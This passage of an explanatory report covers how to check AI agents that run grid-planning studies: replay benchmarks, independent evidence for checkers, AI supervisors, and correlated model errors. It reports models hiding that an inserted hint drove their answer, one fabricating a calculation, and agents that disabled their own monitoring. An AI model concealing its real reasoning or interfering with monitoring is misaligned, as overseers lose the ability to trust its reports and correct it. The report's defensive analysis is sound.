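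Explicit gates still seem uncommon in grid agents. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) rates three published systems as having only a partial or implicit gate. A fourth, in which the language model predicts the results itself, has none.

### Rerunning the study

Huang and colleagues tested whether software can confirm that an agent ran the right study, in addition to checking its results. They collected 519 tasks from eight existing families of power-system benchmarks, on networks of 4 to 9,241 nodes. Their agent, Grid Studio, uses established solvers for every calculation.

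Each task determines the network, the changes to it and the type of study that the answer requires. The evaluators replay Grid Studio's recorded tool calls and inspect the grid state on which the solver ran. In one task, the agent has to take a generator out of service, set the demand at eleven nodes, adjust other generators and report one voltage. It passes only if the voltage is right, all the changes were in force, the solver ran after the last change, and the agent changed nothing else. An agent that accidentally left a line open would fail even if the voltage was right.

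The overall score is

E = 0.25c + 0.25A + 0.5P.

A is the share of tasks with a correct answer, P is the share with both a correct answer and verified work, and c is the average closeness of the answers. An answer within the benchmark's tolerance has a closeness of 1, and a wrong answer counts for less the further off it is, down to 0. A correct answer with verified work therefore earns full marks, a correct answer alone earns half, and a wrong answer earns at most a quarter.

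| System | Score (E) | Passed on networks above 2,000 nodes (of 109) | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Studio | 99.9% | 108 | 13.9 s |
| Power-Agent (Claude Code with published grid tools) | 99.4% | 106 | 16.8 s |
| Codex CLI | 99.4% | 90 | 21.6 s |
| Claude Code | 85.4% | 74 | 22.0 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol without tools | 40.8% | 0 | 58.2 s |

GPT-6.1 Sol had to work from a text description of the network. It answered 250 tasks (48%) correctly but scored only 40.8%, because many of its correct answers lacked verified work. No model without tools had its work verified on a network of more than 39 nodes. A benchmark that scored only the answers would have hidden this.

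Huang and colleagues build Grid Studio, so they have an interest in the result. They extended its tools when a benchmark required a study it could not run, then repeated the affected benchmarks. Their score also gives half its weight to verified work, which Grid Studio was designed to provide. Grid Studio leads the next two systems by only half a point. Its lead in speed is also doubtful, because the measured times leave out an average of 6.7 seconds for starting its solvers but include the time the coding agents take to load their software. Including that startup time would probably put Grid Studio behind Power-Agent. The more useful finding, that a program can check which study an agent ran and on which network, doesn't depend on the ranking.

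Software can check these steps only if the office keeps enough material to rerun the study, and a written summary of the steps is not enough. Meng and colleagues list the material to keep as the cases and scripts that the agent actually used, the solver's settings and outputs, and the runs that failed.

### What a rerun takes for granted

Unlike the benchmark's questions, a request to connect a solar farm doesn't determine which study is right. If an office's instructions name the 2024 network model by mistake, a replay will confirm that the agent used that model, and the study will pass. The benchmark's tasks were also single studies, so they did not test whether an agent chooses a sensible series of studies.

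The records behind the model can be wrong as well. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a local network of 123 nodes with 26 solar installations. Each case involved a request for some of the installations to export more power, which raises the voltage. A checker recalculated the voltages before deciding whether to approve it. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit. With accurate records, the checker approved 3% of the unsafe requests. When the records put one installation on the wrong phase (a phase is one of the three conductors in a typical power line), it approved 42%. Records that gave the wrong position for a switch did not cause this problem, because the error clearly contradicted the measurements.

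Xia then gave the checker evidence from outside the records. It read the voltage y at four points with customer meters, added the rise Δv that the model predicted, and required at each point that

y + Δv ≤ 1.05,

where 1 is the nominal voltage. It also tried out a quarter or half of the requested change and compared the actual rise with the prediction. With the wrong phase in the records, it now approved 12% of unsafe requests. Some errors remained partly because the meters carried the same wrong phase labels. The stricter check also had a cost, since it rejected 22% of the safe requests when the records were accurate.

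Xia also offered this checker as an optional tool to two AI models. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in 93% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Making the check compulsory did not help. When the records contained a wrong phase, 9 of 50 unsafe requests handled by Haiku ended in a voltage violation with the optional check, and 11 of 50 with the compulsory one. The checker had approved nearly all the actions that caused violations, so the value of requiring every study to pass a check depends on the quality of the evidence the check uses.

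A formula like the one for the Welsh speed limits shows why. Let p be the chance that a study is wrong, s the share of errors that come from something the agent and the checker both rely on, and m the chance that the checker misses any other error. The chance that a wrong study passes is

p(s + (1 − s)m).

Suppose 2% of studies are wrong, a quarter of those errors come from assumptions the checker shares, and the checker misses 5% of the rest. Then 0.58% of all studies are wrong and pass. A perfect checker with the same assumptions would lower this only to 0.50%. Keeping the original checker but cutting the shared errors to 5% of all errors would lower it to 0.20%. Once a checker is fairly good, an office gains more by giving it separate evidence, such as meter readings or the developer's own application, than by making it stricter.

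### A second AI model as supervisor

Some mistakes are hard to write a rule for, such as overlooking a memo that changes how a policy applies. A second AI model can read the agent's trace and look for them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how well this works in a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. The agents made honest mistakes and were not trying to hide anything.

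In the live test, the supervisor saw the run up to each irreversible action and could either allow the action or, once per run, replace it. It did not know whether the run would end in failure. To find out whether an intervention helped, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment before the action and had the same agent finish the task five times with the supervisor's replacement and five times with the original action. The supervisor's effect is the difference between the two success rates, so it does not include successes that the agent would have achieved on a second try without help.

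| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Effect on success in failing runs | Intervened in runs heading for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

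All five supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, yet none raised the success rate by as much as half. Some runs contained several mistakes, which a single action could not repair. Timing mattered too. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points when it saw the same failed runs in full and knew that they had failed, about 15 points more than in the live test. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. Three other models that took both tests showed no clear gap. A utility should therefore test a supervisor on live work, since a model that explains past failures well may be worse at preventing new ones.

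For a planning office, the alarm may be more useful than the correction, because an engineer can take over once a study is flagged. If 20 of 1,000 connection studies were flawed, a supervisor with Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates would flag 19 of them along with 78 sound ones. An engineer could then closely examine those 97 studies, about one in five of which would contain an error. At GPT-6 Luna's rates, there would be 314 false alarms. These rates are probably optimistic, because Canale and Soulis used only runs whose outcome hardly changed when the agent tried again, and all the agents were small models. Gemini's false alarm rate was also measured on only 25 successful runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The monitors that Sun and colleagues tested on real coding sessions were much worse at separating the sessions that needed attention from the rest.

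### When two models agree

A supervisor is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent opinions the panel was worth with the formula

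n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, n is about 2.2. By the same formula, an agent and one reviewer would be worth about 1.4 opinions. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong together.

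Kohli used models that are now more than a year old and questions on which people often disagree, so the figure may not carry over to grid studies. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors, even between two different kinds of AI judge. Comparing answers more closely doesn't always help, because models that share an internally consistent error leave no contradiction to detect, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). If the agent and its reviewer both misread ERCOT's cutoff date, they will agree on the year, and their reasoning will look sound.

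### Whether the agent's reasons are the real ones

A human or AI reviewer who reads a trace also depends on the agent's account of its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted a suggested answer into a question. Of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%. In one trigonometry problem, a model worked backwards from the suggested answer while presenting what looked like an ordinary calculation.

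Stated reasoning is more reliable in some cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent that works through a long contingency problem in writing probably depends on what it writes. Choosing a model year takes little reasoning, so the agent's stated reason for that choice deserves less trust.

Experiments are a better test of an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds odd behaviour in AI models, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. After the system renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, so the names had probably caused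 it.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked other AI models to predict the effects of such edits from the transcript. Tools that read the first model's internal activity did not improve the predictions. When the system examined reasoning models, it also found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from the models' visible reasoning. A planning office can use this method without special tools. If an agent explains that it chose the 2025 network model because the plant opens on 1 July 2024, an engineer can change the date to 1 May in a copy and run that step again. If the explanation is accurate, the agent should now choose the 2024 model.

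In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had interfered with their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The software that checks an agent should therefore run where the agent cannot change it.

### Dividing the work, and checking the checker

Software checks better than people do wherever a question has a computable answer. It can confirm that the solver used the named network, that the contingency analysis covered every outage, that voltages stayed within limits and that the costs add up, and it does this as thoroughly on the thousandth study as on the first. People should decide which future grid and level of demand to assume, what the project is meant to achieve, and how to weigh cost against risk, because someone has to answer for these choices and they often depend on facts missing from the data. Sharma and Pursiainen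 describe a similar arrangement, which they call "human-in-command", in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the conditions under which the system must refer a decision to them.

An engineer's choices then become the specification that software checks the agent's work against. The engineer does much of the work at the start of a study, before the agent runs anything, and reviews the flagged cases later. Green ticks can give an engineer misplaced confidence, so the report should list the assumptions as unchecked until a named person has confirmed them.

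Someone also has to test the checking software. A second AI model would help only if it made different errors, and it would need checking too. Testing the software on cases with known answers gives stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues tested one of their own checks on 31 sampled tasks, giving it both correct grid states and states that lacked a required change. It accepted all the correct states and rejected the faulty ones, except in two tasks where the missing change made no difference. An office can run its seeded errors through the software in the same way before any engineer sees them, and repeat the test after every update. The office also needs an alarm for when the checking software stops working, as NERC requires for the alarm software in control rooms.

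The engineer who runs these tests should not report to the team that develops the agent. Once the plant is operating, the engineer should also compare some approved studies with meter readings, because known cases alone can't show how good a checker is. A checker that catches all 30 seeded errors could still miss up to about one in ten errors of the same kind, and the seeded errors include only mistakes someone has already thought of. The office should add any real error that gets past the software to the test set.
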